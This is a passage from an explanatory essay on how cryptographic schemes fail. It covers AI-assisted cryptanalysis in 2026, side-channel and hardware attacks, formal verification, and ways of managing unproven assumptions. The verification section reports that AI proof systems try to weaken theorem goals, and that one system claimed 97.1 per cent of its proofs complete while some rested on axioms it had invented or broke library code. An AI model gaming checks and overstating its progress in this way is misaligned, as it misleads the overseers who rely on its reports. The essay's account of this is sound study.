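AI also helped to refute attacks. On 25 June, a month before Anthropic's paper, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an algorithm that would recover HAWK keys in polynomial time if four assumptions from number theory held. The algorithm repeatedly rewrites the problem in random equivalent forms until it reaches an easy one, so its running time depends on how rare the easy forms are.

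Saarinen implemented much of the algorithm in two days with the help of two AI models. In dimension 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts passed the critical stage, and in dimension 16 none of 51 did. When the dimension doubled, a quantity related to the expected number of attempts rose from 242 to 87,330, a factor of about 360. Under the claimed bound, the number of attempts should have grown by a factor of about 8. Two dimensions are too few to prove a trend, but the experiments suggested a problem with the fourth assumption. On 30 June, Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that they had left many cases out of a count. The algorithm appears to take longer than polynomial time.

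The second claim would have had far wider consequences. In early August Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s led to Shor's algorithm, posted a draft of a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. The goal in this problem is to find a secret number, given many quantum states that all depend on it and each have a known random label. Earlier reductions by Regev and others would turn a fast solution into an attack on learning with errors, the problem that much of lattice cryptography is based on.

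*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes how experts checked the draft. Within days, a group that included Simon had found gaps in two of its central lemmas, and AI models had assisted some of the readers. The gaps left open whether the algorithm works, but by 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that it cannot. The algorithm uses only about the top third of each label, and they showed that this third contains almost no information about the secret's last bit. Any algorithm of the same type that keeps so little has an advantage of at most about 2^(-n/3). Simon posted a revised version in October, but the three have not withdrawn their result.

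### Structured lattices in November

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that unreleased Claude models had found. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for exchanging keys and signing. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that nobody has found a practical break of RSA, despite rumours that an AI model had broken it.

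The new algorithm is faster than earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. A group of cryptographers who reviewed the papers before publication estimated that an attack on even the weakest version of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 operations (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). They found no new attack that runs on ordinary computers and no improved quantum attack on lattices without extra algebraic structure.

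The result matters because ML-KEM uses that structure to keep its keys small. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes the argument by ML-KEM's designers that the best known attacks don't use the structure, so one can estimate the scheme's security as if it were absent. This is still true at practical key sizes, where the older attacks remain much faster. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones.

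These conclusions are provisional. Lean, the proof-checking language, confirms the proofs of formal versions of the theorems, but only AI models have compared those versions with the papers. Human mathematicians had not independently checked the proofs when Martin wrote, and the reviewers called their statement an initial assessment.

### Is public-key encryption more exposed?

Most of the famous mathematical problems that AI has solved have little practical use. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* singles out one open question that matters in practice, namely whether two strangers can share a secret over a public channel at all. If they cannot, we live at best in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt, a world without public-key encryption.

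Green gives a technical reason to expect more trouble for public-key schemes than for symmetric ciphers. Researchers know only a handful of mathematical structures with the hidden shortcut that a public-key scheme needs, and none has been studied enough to rule out better attacks. The designer of a symmetric cipher needs no shortcut and can deliberately make the operations messy. If an attack improves, the designer can add rounds, which usually takes little extra computation.

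The results from 2026 only partly fit this argument. HAWK, McEliece and structured lattices all lost some security because of their structure, while attacks on AES barely improved. But SpoC is symmetric and was completely broken. The advance against LEA was also larger than the one against HAWK, and the full cipher is protected only by the rounds the attack does not reach. AES has been a standard since 2001, whereas HAWK was four years old, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of structure from that of scrutiny.

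HAWK is also weak evidence about public-key encryption, because it is a signature scheme. Signatures need only one-way functions, and NIST has already standardized a signature scheme, SLH-DSA, whose security depends on hash functions. Users lost a compact option when HAWK was broken, but they would have no replacement for public-key encryption if every problem it uses failed in a comparable way. The argument that public-key encryption is more exposed therefore depends more on the shortage of alternatives than on the attacks found so far.

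### How much does survival count?

The attacks of 2026 could mean that schemes had seemed secure because few people had examined them closely, and that AI is now removing this protection. They could instead mean that the schemes that survive will deserve more trust. Vinod Vaikuntanathan took the second view in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), saying that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography because nothing else would make us trust it more.

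Both can be right, depending on how likely a search is to find a flaw that exists. Suppose we give a scheme a 10 per cent chance of having a serious flaw. If a search would find such a flaw 80 per cent of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If the search would find it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance barely falls, to about 9 per cent.

Nobody has measured how likely a model is to find a new flaw. Mythos 5 achieved 86 per cent on known attacks, but that is probably too high an estimate for new ones because the answers had been published. The HAWK and AES projects also suggest that a model's first failure is weak evidence that no attack exists. One copy dismissed the idea that later succeeded, and another said the task was hopeless until a researcher insisted that it keep trying.

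A scheme's survival can count as evidence of its security only if outsiders know that someone searched for attacks. Companies have more reason to announce an attack than to publish the budget, prompts and records of a search that found nothing. AI Frontiers adds that intelligence agencies would probably keep a major break secret. So if a scheme has no published attack, it may have survived a thorough search, nobody may have tried to break it, or someone may have broken it and kept the result secret.

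A failed AI search is also better evidence of security against some kinds of attack than others. A model that has read the whole literature can try combinations of known tools that no human team had time to try, and a scheme that withstands a long, documented search of this kind is much less likely to fail as HAWK did. Nobody can say how likely today's models are to find an attack that needs a new idea, as Shor's algorithm did, so their failure to find one supports the assumption much less.

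## How do sound schemes fail in use?

A scheme can fail even if nobody finds an attack on its hardness assumption, because the proof covers only what the security game lets the adversary see and do. For example, a server might obey only messages with a valid 16-byte authentication tag. In the usual game, the adversary can ask for the tags of messages she chooses, and then has to produce a valid tag for a new message. For each guess, she learns only whether the server accepts it. If the tags look random to her, she can only guess blindly, which takes up to 2^128 tries.

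Now suppose the server compares the submitted tag with the correct one byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch, as standard comparison functions often do to save time. Eve writes a message and tries all 256 values for the first byte of its tag. The server rejects 255 of them after one comparison, but the correct value takes slightly longer because the server goes on to check the second byte. Eve keeps that value and repeats the process for the next byte. A 16-byte tag takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries. The timing differences are tiny, so she may have to repeat measurements to average out noise, but even a million measurements per try total only about 2^32 measurements.

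In 2007 hobbyists used this method on Microsoft's Xbox 360, which checked a 16-byte tag on its startup software in this way. This let them install an older version with a known security hole. The remedy is to compare all 16 bytes every time, combine the differences, and check the result only at the end.

### Timing attacks on keys

Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a computation takes can also reveal private keys. To decrypt an RSA message, a computer raises the ciphertext to a secret power d. The simplest method goes through the bits of d one at a time. At each bit it squares a running value, then multiplies it by the ciphertext if the bit is 1.

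Eve records how long the computer takes to decrypt many known ciphertexts. If she already knows the first few bits of d, she can reproduce each calculation up to that point and predict which ciphertexts would make the next multiplication slow. If the next bit is 1, those decryptions take longer on average. If it is 0, they don't, because the computer skips that multiplication. She can therefore find a 2,048-bit exponent with about 2,048 yes-or-no decisions, without factoring anything. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh used a different timing attack to recover an RSA key from a web server over a local network.

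Programmers respond with constant-time code, in which secrets never affect which instructions run, which memory addresses the program reads, or the inputs of instructions whose running time varies. Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) showed in *KyberSlash* how easy it is to miss a violation. They examined Kyber, which NIST standardized as ML-KEM. Its official reference code had carefully avoided branches and memory accesses that depend on secrets.

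Decryption in Kyber produces 256 numbers between 0 and 3,328, and the program turns each into one bit of the message. It doubles the number, adds 1,664, divides by 3,329 and checks whether the quotient is odd. Many processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, usually replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication, so a programmer checking the compiled program might find no division. But in the compiler GCC, a common setting that makes programs smaller disables this replacement.

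An attacker exploits the division by constructing ciphertexts whose decryption depends on a small part of the secret key. Kyber defends against such ciphertexts. The receiver re-encrypts the decrypted message, and if the result does not match the ciphertext that arrived, she uses a fake key that looks random to the sender. The security proof covers an attacker who sees these keys, but not one who sees how long they took to compute. Bernstein and colleagues used the division described above to recover keys from a Raspberry Pi 2 in two to four hours. A similar division elsewhere in the code let them recover keys from a smaller chip within four minutes. Each attack succeeded in all ten tests. Developers quickly corrected the affected libraries.

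Compilers can also reintroduce branches that programmers have removed. To choose between x and y without a branch, a constant-time program turns the secret bit into a mask of all ones or all zeros and combines both values with it. Some versions of the compiler LLVM detect that this arithmetic has the same effect as an "if" statement and substitute a branch. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) tested eight cryptographic libraries with many compilers, settings and processor types. They found that the compiler had introduced secret-dependent branches in 429 of 5,716 compiled programs, or 7.5 per cent. The affected libraries included HACL*, whose source code had been formally proved free of such leaks.

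This percentage is not the share of users at risk, because Schneider and colleagues used library versions from March 2023, the common processor types had fewer problems than the rare ones, and some of the leaks may be impossible to exploit. But the study also excluded instructions with variable running times, so it would not have caught KyberSlash.

### Security games that include leakage

Cryptographers can instead include the leak in the security game. In 2009 Adi Akavia, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan proposed a definition in which the adversary chooses any efficiently computable function of the secret key with an output of at most λ bits, and receives that output. She must choose the function before she sees the ciphertext she must attack, since otherwise she could ask for the decrypted message. They proved that Regev's lattice-based encryption scheme meets this definition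 if λ is small enough relative to the length of the key.

The theorem covers timing, power use and any other source of leakage, including ones nobody has discovered, but someone has to establish λ for the actual device. If a smart card leaks a hundredth of a bit about its key with every signature, it could leak 1,000 bits over 100,000 signatures. Later definitions allow some leakage in every period and let the device refresh its key in between, but they still need a limit for each period, which can't be derived mathematically. An engineer can measure what current equipment picks up, but a better sensor might pick up more. Like a hardness assumption, such a limit is an unproven claim about what attackers can do, but it concerns one device and usually gets far less scrutiny.

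Another approach, masking, hides each secret bit by splitting it into random shares. With three shares, the device draws two bits at random and chooses the third so that the XOR of all three equals the secret. Any two shares are then random. Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner showed in 2003 how to compute on such shares so that an attacker who can read any t wires in a circuit learns nothing. The number of operations grows roughly as t².

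The security proof for masking assumes that every wire leaks separately. In a real chip, signals arrive at slightly different times, so a brief fluctuation on one wire can depend on several shares at once. Stefan Mangard and colleagues used this effect in 2005 to attack masked AES hardware.

### Predictable random numbers

The security proofs also assume that the user draws her secrets at random. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed two lines from Debian's copy of OpenSSL, the library that many web servers use for encryption. A debugging tool had warned that these lines used uninitialized memory. One of them added fresh randomness to OpenSSL's random number generator. The only input that still varied was the process number that Linux gives each running program, which had at most 32,768 values.

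As a result, there were only about 32,768 possible keys for each key type and kind of processor. A 2,048-bit RSA key made on an affected system passed every test of a single key but offered about 15 bits of security. An attacker could generate all the keys in advance and try each of them. Luciano Bello discovered the error in 2008, after the faulty code had been in use for well over a year. Users had to replace every affected key as well as the software.

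Poor randomness can also make factoring easy. In 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues collected millions of public keys from the internet and found that some devices had generated their keys just after starting up, when they had hardly any randomness. Two such devices often chose the same first prime but a different second one. Suppose one publishes 8051 and the other 7387. Euclid's algorithm quickly finds their greatest common divisor, 83, which gives 8051 = 83 × 97 and 7387 = 83 × 89. Heninger and colleagues used this method to obtain the private keys of about 0.5 per cent of the secure web hosts they scanned. The hardness assumption for factoring was unaffected, because it is about a product of two independently drawn primes.

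Some schemes need fresh randomness every time someone uses them. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves, the signer has a private key x and draws a new secret number k for every message. The signature consists of a number r, which depends only on k, and

s = (h + r·x)/k,

where h is the hash of the message and all arithmetic is modulo a public prime n. If the signer uses k twice, both signatures contain the same r, so anyone can notice. Subtracting the two equations removes x:

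1. s1 - s2 = (h1 - h2)/k, so k = (h1 - h2)/(s1 - s2).
2. With k known, the first equation gives x = (s1·k - h1)/r.

Suppose n = 101 and r = 20, and the hashes 40 and 70 have signature values 55 and 61. Then the reused number k is (-30)/(-6) = 5, and the private key x is (275 - 40)/20, which is 37 modulo 101. At the end of 2010, a group called fail0verflow announced that Sony had used the same k for every signature on PlayStation 3 software. The group could therefore compute Sony's private key and sign any program so that the console would accept it.

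Even a slight regularity in k can expose the private key. Fabian Bäumer and Marcus Brinkmann found in 2024 that, for one type of key, the remote-login program PuTTY always set the first 9 of k's 521 bits to zero. An attacker can recover the private key from about 60 signatures, because the regularity turns the task into a lattice problem with few enough dimensions for a computer to solve easily.

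### Errors in the code

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, involved no cryptographic calculation. The TLS protocol, which protects web traffic, lets a client check that a connection still works by sending a short text for the server to send back. The request also states the length of the text, and OpenSSL did not check that this length was correct. A client could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive the byte followed by nearly 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory. This could include passwords, other users' messages and the server's private key. The flaw had been in released versions for two years, and about 17 per cent of secure web servers had it.

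Experts then reviewed OpenSSL much more closely, but many errors remained. According to an announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), the security company AISLE's AI system first discovered all twelve flaws disclosed with OpenSSL's release of 27 January 2026. AISLE says its researchers validated each one. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits the discovery of a missing check, which can let a malicious file overwrite memory, to two AISLE researchers and one other finder. Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* reports that some of the twelve had gone undetected for decades. Stanislav Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, claims that AISLE also found five of the seven flaws OpenSSL fixed in April.

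These are a company's counts of its own successes, and the flaws differ widely in severity. Still, they show that many errors remained in one of the world's most closely examined cryptographic libraries after years of expert review. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK, found exploitable flaws in several major cryptographic libraries. All of these flaws were programming errors, not weaknesses in the algorithms.

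### Attacks on the hardware

A correct program can fail if the machine does not execute it correctly. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in tightly packed rows. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip bits that the program has no permission to change. This effect, called Rowhammer, occurred in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

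Kaveh Razavi and colleagues used it in 2016 against RSA. Their attacker rented a virtual machine on the same physical computer as the victim, who had stored an authorized user's public key. The attacker flipped one bit of the key's modulus. The new modulus was no longer a product of two large primes, and other integers are often much easier to factor. For example, changing one bit of 8051 = 83 × 97 can give 8055 = 3 × 3 × 5 × 179. The attacker factored the new modulus, calculated a matching private key and logged in.

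Manufacturers have added protections since then, but in 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits in all 15 recent memory modules they tested from one large manufacturer, SK Hynix. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates formal proofs of safety, describes engineering models as a stack in which each layer relies on the one below. He cites Rowhammer as an example of an attack below the digital layer, and thinks attackers are staying ahead of the fixes.

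Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that encrypt a program's memory to protect its data even from the owner of the machine, so that customers can run confidential software in somebody else's data centre. The processor also uses a secret signing key to certify to customers that the protected program is running. In autumn 2025, three attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail defeated this kind of protection with small circuit boards placed between the processor and its memory. The cheapest cost about $50, and TEE.fail, which also worked on the latest type of memory, needed less than $1,000 of equipment.

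These attacks exploited a trade-off in the memory encryption, which produces the same ciphertext whenever the processor writes the same value to the same address. In WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacker watches for repeated ciphertexts while the chip computes an ECDSA signature, and works out the secret number k from the pattern. Knowing k for one signature is enough to calculate the signing key, by the second step of the algebra above. The attacker can then falsely certify that a program is running under protection. TEE.fail also extracted a key from OpenSSL's constant-time signing code, which is designed to prevent leaks through timing, because this leak came from the values in memory.

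The attacks did not break AES itself. A stricter security game, in which the adversary sees many ciphertexts of messages she chooses, rules out encryption that always turns equal messages into equal ciphertexts. Meeting that standard for a server's whole memory would take extra storage and time. Intel and AMD replied that their protection did not cover physical attacks. A customer who bought such a processor to keep data from the operator of a data centre may not have known that the guarantee excluded physical attacks by that operator.

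### What machine-checked code guarantees

Proofs about the program itself can rule out many coding errors. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, applied this method to SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. They wrote the published standards in Lean, the language of a proof checker, and used other tools to translate the library's Rust code into Lean. They then proved that the code matches the standards on every permitted input and that the program never crashes.

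The proofs cover about 16,700 lines of code, including SymCrypt's versions of SHA-3 and ML-KEM and some experimental programs. AI agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. Lean checks these proofs, but people still have to check about 2,800 lines that state what the standards require and how certain processor instructions behave.

One of the errors Ho and colleagues found was in a Rust function that does a constant-time comparison for FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. An earlier version of FrodoKEM stopped comparing ciphertexts at the first difference, and attackers could exploit the timing. The Rust function instead collects all differences between two lists in one 16-bit number d, which is 0 only if the lists are equal. It then subtracts 1 from d, discards the last 8 bits and keeps the next 8. If these are all ones, the function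 treats the lists as equal.

This works for d = 0, because the computer represents -1 as a string of ones. But if each bit position differs in at least one pair of entries, d = 65,535. Subtracting 1 and discarding 8 bits leaves 255, which is also eight ones, so the function reports that two different lists are equal. The correct program discards 16 bits. The mistake could make FrodoKEM's response to an invalid ciphertext depend on the decrypted secret, which the check was supposed to prevent.

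The theorem for the corrected function would also hold for a function that stopped at the first mismatch, because the theorem covers only the output, not the running time. Ho and colleagues explicitly exclude side channels. SymCrypt's developers test the compiled programs for known leaks on one common processor family, but this testing does not prove that there are no leaks. The theorems also assume that the Rust compiler, the translation tools and the hardware work correctly. Programs written in the specialized language Jasmin can be proved correct, cryptographically secure and resistant to timing attacks, and Jasmin's compiler has its own proof. But each program works on only one type of processor.

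A proof must also prove the intended theorem. Ho and colleagues report that AI models still try to weaken the goal or add false assumptions, so people need to review the theorem statements carefully. An early version of the AI system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reported that it had completed 97.1 per cent of the proofs for a widely used elliptic-curve library. An audit found that 11 of these proofs relied on axioms the system had invented, and another 5 had broken other parts of the library.

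Human experts can make similar mistakes. In February 2026 a dispute began over libcrux, a partly verified library by the company Cryspen. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) defended the company's methods. Bhargavan had helped develop HACL*, which generates 135,000 lines of code from verified sources. In nine years of use, its developers had twice found errors in the specifications. Users had more often found errors in the small amount of unverified code around it. Bhargavan acknowledged two recent bugs in unverified parts of libcrux, but wrote that nobody had found any in the verified code.

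The security firm Symbolic Software replied with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which describes three errors in the specification and proofs of ML-KEM. One formula in the specification decompressed 0 to 832 instead of 0. The second error was a step that added two polynomials written in incompatible forms. The third was a lemma stating that numbers that can be as large as 4,095 always fit into a single bit. The proof checker should have rejected this lemma, but by default the build system accepted the relevant files without checking their proofs.

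The running code was correct in all three places, so these errors did not endanger users, but the documentation claimed a proof where none existed. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen flaws in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi argues that the tool which translates libcrux's Rust code for the proof checker can change the code's meaning. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted sixteen flaws in six projects from the company that develops libcrux. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, so all these counts come from one critic, but they are consistent with Bhargavan's account that most errors occur outside the verified code.

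### How often is the mathematics at fault?

In all the attacks described here, the security theorem remained true, but its description of the system was false. The theorem about tags assumes that a server reveals only "yes" or "no", and the one about RSA encryption assumes that nobody else can read the memory where the key is stored. Developers could therefore usually fix the problem with corrected software and new keys, without new mathematics. But the proof did not help them find the problem, because it does not list what its description leaves out.

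Adi Shamir, who broke the Merkle–Hellman knapsack, has said that "cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." Two studies support him. David Lazar and colleagues examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities in a public database from January 2011 to May 2014. They attributed 17 per cent to errors in cryptographic libraries and 83 per cent to applications that misused them. In 2021 Jenny Blessing and colleagues studied vulnerabilities in eight cryptographic libraries and classified only 27 per cent as cryptographic problems, while 37 per cent were memory errors like Heartbleed.

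These figures count reported flaws, not successful breaches, and they give a minor bug the same weight as a catastrophic one. Such databases are designed to record faults in products, so a better factoring algorithm, which would appear in a research paper, might never receive an entry. Schemes with weak mathematics often fail before many people use them, as SIKE and HAWK did. An intelligence agency that broke a standard scheme would not report it.

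Attackers do use mathematical breaks when an old scheme remains in service. Flame, espionage software discovered in 2012, carried a Microsoft signature that its makers had forged in 2010 by exploiting collisions in the hash function MD5, about six years after researchers published the first such collisions. The available counts are good evidence that ordinary attackers usually find an easier way in than cryptanalysis, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely a mathematical break of a current standard is.

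## How do cryptographers build on claims they cannot prove?

Cryptographers manage the risk of a mathematical break by preferring assumptions that outsiders can test, setting security margins in case attacks improve, combining schemes that rely on different problems, and planning how to replace schemes. For a few tasks they avoid hardness assumptions altogether, but this requires long keys or trusted parties.

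### Assumptions that somebody could refute

*On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) begins with a cryptographer, Alice, who has designed a signature scheme. Her proof that it is secure assumes that nobody can forge signatures made with her new function and her new hash. Her colleague Bob cannot tell whether this assumption is any weaker than the claim that the scheme is secure. To avoid such circular arguments, Naor proposes judging an assumption by how easily a public challenge could refute it if it were false.

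To set a factoring challenge, a designer can multiply two random primes, publish the product N and delete the primes. Anyone can check a claimed factorization by multiplying the factors and comparing the result with N, so nobody has to trust a referee. RSA-250 came from a published list of such challenges.

A single number is not quite enough, though. If two products in a million are easy to factor, the claim that no attacker succeeds on more than one in a million is false, but a random challenge would almost certainly be hard. The designer could publish several million products and ask for the factors of any one, but that challenge would be huge. Naor instead publishes a short hash function and a target value, and accepts the factors of any suitable product that hashes to the target. So many products hash to the target that some are almost certainly easy to factor, yet the challenge stays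 short and easy to check.

Naor sorts assumptions by the kind of challenge they allow. In the table, ε is the assumed upper limit on any attacker's probability of success.

| Class | How to refute a false assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Solve a short challenge that anyone can check quickly | Factoring |
| Falsifiable | Solve a challenge whose size may grow with 1/ε | RSA: computing roots modulo N without knowing its factors |
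| Somewhat falsifiable | Hand over the attack program, which the judge may have to run | Finding two RSA inputs whose outputs differ by a given amount, after seeing many such pairs |
| None of these | No known test | Knowledge of exponent |

The knowledge-of-exponent assumption concerns someone who is given two group elements, g and h, and must raise both to the same power. With g = 2 and h = 16 modulo 23, for example, she can choose the power 3 and output 8 and 2. Choosing the power first seems to be the only way to do this. The assumption is that for every efficient algorithm that outputs such a pair, another efficient algorithm outputs the same pair together with the power. To refute this, a critic would have to present such an algorithm and prove that no efficient program can extract the power from it, which nobody knows how to do.

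Some designers use assumptions of this kind anyway because they have no alternative. Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs showed in 2011 that no black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption can prove the security of very short non-interactive proofs for all of NP. AES is also used despite lacking a good challenge, and Naor calls designing an efficient block cipher that has one the outstanding open problem.

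A falsifiable assumption can still make an argument circular. The claim that Alice's scheme is secure may itself be falsifiable, because an attacker could refute it by winning the scheme's security game. Goldwasser's requirement that an assumption be independent of the scheme prevents this circularity. In the basic form of assumption that she and Kalai recommended in 2016, an efficient algorithm draws a problem at random, the attacker works on it alone, and an efficient test decides whether the attacker's answer is correct. In another form, the attacker must tell two distributions apart.

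Factoring meets this standard, but the "one more discrete logarithm" assumption does not, because it involves an attacker who can ask a helper for any ℓ discrete logarithms and must find ℓ + 1. Designers have used this assumption to prove the security of several signature and identification schemes. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, report that the problem's difficulty compared with related problems depends heavily on the group, and conclude that it is often unclear how hard an interactive problem is.

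### Many schemes, few problems

Reductions let cryptographers base the security of many schemes on a few hard problems. Most public-key schemes in use rely on factoring, discrete logarithms or lattice problems, so researchers looking for attacks can focus on those. AI Frontiers infers from the roughly 2,300 papers submitted to the field's main preprint archive in 2025 that only a few thousand researchers are active, with perhaps a few hundred in each branch of post-quantum cryptography. If every scheme relied on its own hard problem, almost no one would be trying to break most of these problems.

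Analysts also have little to gain from attacking unusual problems. As Koblitz and Menezes point out, an algorithm that solves the problem behind a security proof may invalidate the proof without breaking the scheme. The designers can then publish a new proof from a slightly different assumption, and the analyst has wasted her effort. A problem attracts more attackers if solving it is equivalent to breaking the scheme.

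When many systems rely on the same few problems, one break can compromise many of them. Shor's algorithm would break RSA, Diffie–Hellman key exchange and elliptic-curve signatures. Lattices could become a similar single point of failure. Daniel Bernstein, who helped design Classic McEliece, complained on the cr.yp.to blog in April 2025 that NIST was heading for at least six post-quantum signature standards but had only one for encryption, ML-KEM. NIST planned to add HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, but HQC's designers had just announced changes after someone pointed out flaws.

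### Public attacks and safety margins

An open competition gives rival designers a reason to attack each other's work. The standards body publishes its requirements, teams submit full specifications and code, and anyone may try to break the submissions over several rounds. NIST chose AES this way from fifteen candidates, and in 2017 it accepted 69 submissions to its post-quantum competition. By Bernstein's count in 2023, almost half of the 69 were easier to break than the competition allowed. SIKE and HAWK each lasted several years and at least two rounds before they failed.

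Cryptographers also choose key sizes that leave a margin in case attacks improve. According to Bernstein's post, attacks on the smallest version of Classic McEliece need about 2^157 bit operations with ideas from the 1980s, and about 2^151 with the best methods known in 2025. All Bitcoin mining in 2024 took about 2^112 bit operations, and Bernstein thinks a large attacker would have trouble reaching 2^120. Attacks would therefore have to improve by a factor of more than a billion to become practical.

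Attacks on lattices have improved faster. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking a lattice scheme in dimension 256 would take 2^150 operations. By 2025 NIST gave a range of 2^135 to 2^158 bit operations for dimension 512, so a similar level of security now takes about twice the dimension. Bernstein has an interest in this comparison, and the two estimates may not count operations in the same way. His post also predates the 2026 attacks on McEliece. According to AI Frontiers, preliminary estimates for one of these attacks put the computation needed to find a key below NIST's security thresholds.

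Even estimates of how much computation known attacks need can be wrong. Bernstein reports that earlier analyses of attacks on McEliece had overlooked one step and made the scheme look about 10 bits weaker than it was. The error hardly affected the choice of parameters, because the designers had fixed a maximum key size, such as one megabyte, and looked for the strongest parameters that fit. This procedure yields nearly the same parameters whether the best attack takes 2^247 or 2^257 operations.

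A margin protects users against gradual improvements in attacks, but it may be too small for a sudden one. The attack on HAWK-512 removed at least 42 of its 150 bits of security at once, more than the margin of the smallest McEliece version.

Financial Cryptography's *Hubristic Cryptography* (2004) quotes a textbook's "Fundamental Tenet of Cryptography", that if many smart people have failed to solve a problem, it probably won't be solved soon. Survival time alone supports only a weak version of this. AES has been a standard for 25 years. If the chance of a break had been 11 per cent every year, the cipher would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of surviving this long, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level its record rules out only yearly risks above 11 per cent. RSA has survived attacks by ordinary computers for 49 years, which by the same calculation rules out only yearly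 risks above 6 per cent.

The details of failed attacks are much better evidence of a scheme's security than its age. Since 2000, cryptanalysts have not got past seven of the ten rounds of AES with a 128-bit key, except with methods that barely improve on trying every key. They also understand why their main techniques stop working after a few rounds. A scheme that had been ignored for 25 years would lack this evidence.

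The public record can also lag behind what attackers know. By 1974, IBM's designers of DES, the cipher that AES replaced, had discovered a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened DES against it but kept the attack secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990. Until then, other designers had no way to know that their ciphers needed protection against it.

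### Hybrids

Cryptographers can avoid relying on a single hard problem by combining two. Modern browsers often combine X25519, a key exchange based on elliptic curves, with ML-KEM, which is based on lattices. Each produces a shared secret, and the browser and server hash both secrets together to get the key for their session. An attacker needs both secrets to compute that key, so it stays safe if either a quantum computer breaks X25519 or a new attack on lattices breaks ML-KEM, as long as the other scheme holds.

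The way the secrets are combined matters. Suppose we simply took the XOR of the ML-KEM secret K1 and the X25519 secret K2, and used the same public keys for many sessions. Eve records a session with ciphertexts c1 and c2, where c2 is the sender's temporary X25519 key. In a strict security game, she may ask for the session key of any other pair of ciphertexts. She proceeds as follows:

1. She creates her own second ciphertext c2*, for which she knows the secret K2*.
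2. She submits c1 with c2*, receives K1 XOR K2*, and removes K2* to get K1.
3. She does the same with c2 and a first ciphertext of her own to get K2.

She now has the session key, although neither part has failed. Including the ciphertexts in the hash prevents this, because changing c2 then changes the key unpredictably.

X-Wing, a design that Manuel Barbosa and colleagues published in 2024, hashes both secrets together with the X25519 ciphertext and public key. Their proofs give an exact condition for each kind of failure:

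- **If X25519 fails**, the session key remains secure if ML-KEM withstands attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted, and the hash function SHA3-256 gives random-looking output when ML-KEM's secret is its key.
- **If the lattice problem behind ML-KEM fails**, the session key remains secure if attackers cannot compute X25519 secrets, even with a helper that tells them whether a guess is correct. This proof treats SHA3-256 as a random oracle. It also assumes that nobody can find a second ML-KEM ciphertext with the same secret, which ML-KEM's internal hashing should ensure even if the lattice problem is easy.

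A hybrid therefore replaces the assumption "this problem is hard" with "at least one of these two problems is hard", and adds assumptions about a hash function. If each problem had a 10 per cent chance of being broken while a message must stay secret, and the breaks were independent, the chance of both being broken would be only 1 per cent. But they may not be independent, since a discovery that made all public-key encryption impossible would break both. The breaks also need not happen at the same time, because Eve can record a session today and decrypt it once both problems have been broken. A programming error in either part could also expose the memory that holds both secrets.

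Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, observes that a party who breaks one assumption, construction or system can reduce the trust that everyone else should place in any other. He sees this as another reason to study combinations of schemes.

How much data a hybrid adds depends on which systems it combines. Adding ML-KEM to X25519 means sending about a kilobyte more in each direction. Classic McEliece would offer more diversity, but its smallest public key takes 261,120 bytes, compared with 800 for the smallest version of ML-KEM. Its ciphertexts are smaller, at 96 bytes instead of 768. According to a calculation on the cr.yp.to blog, McEliece uses less total traffic once a sender has used the same public key about 388 times. The private network program Rosenpass uses McEliece for its long-lived keys and Kyber, ML-KEM's predecessor, for its temporary ones.

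### Levin's universal function

Levin's universal one-way function takes this idea to its extreme by combining all possible candidate one-way functions. To combine two candidates f1 and f2, we give each its own random input and output both results. An attacker has to invert both, so the combination is one-way if either candidate is.

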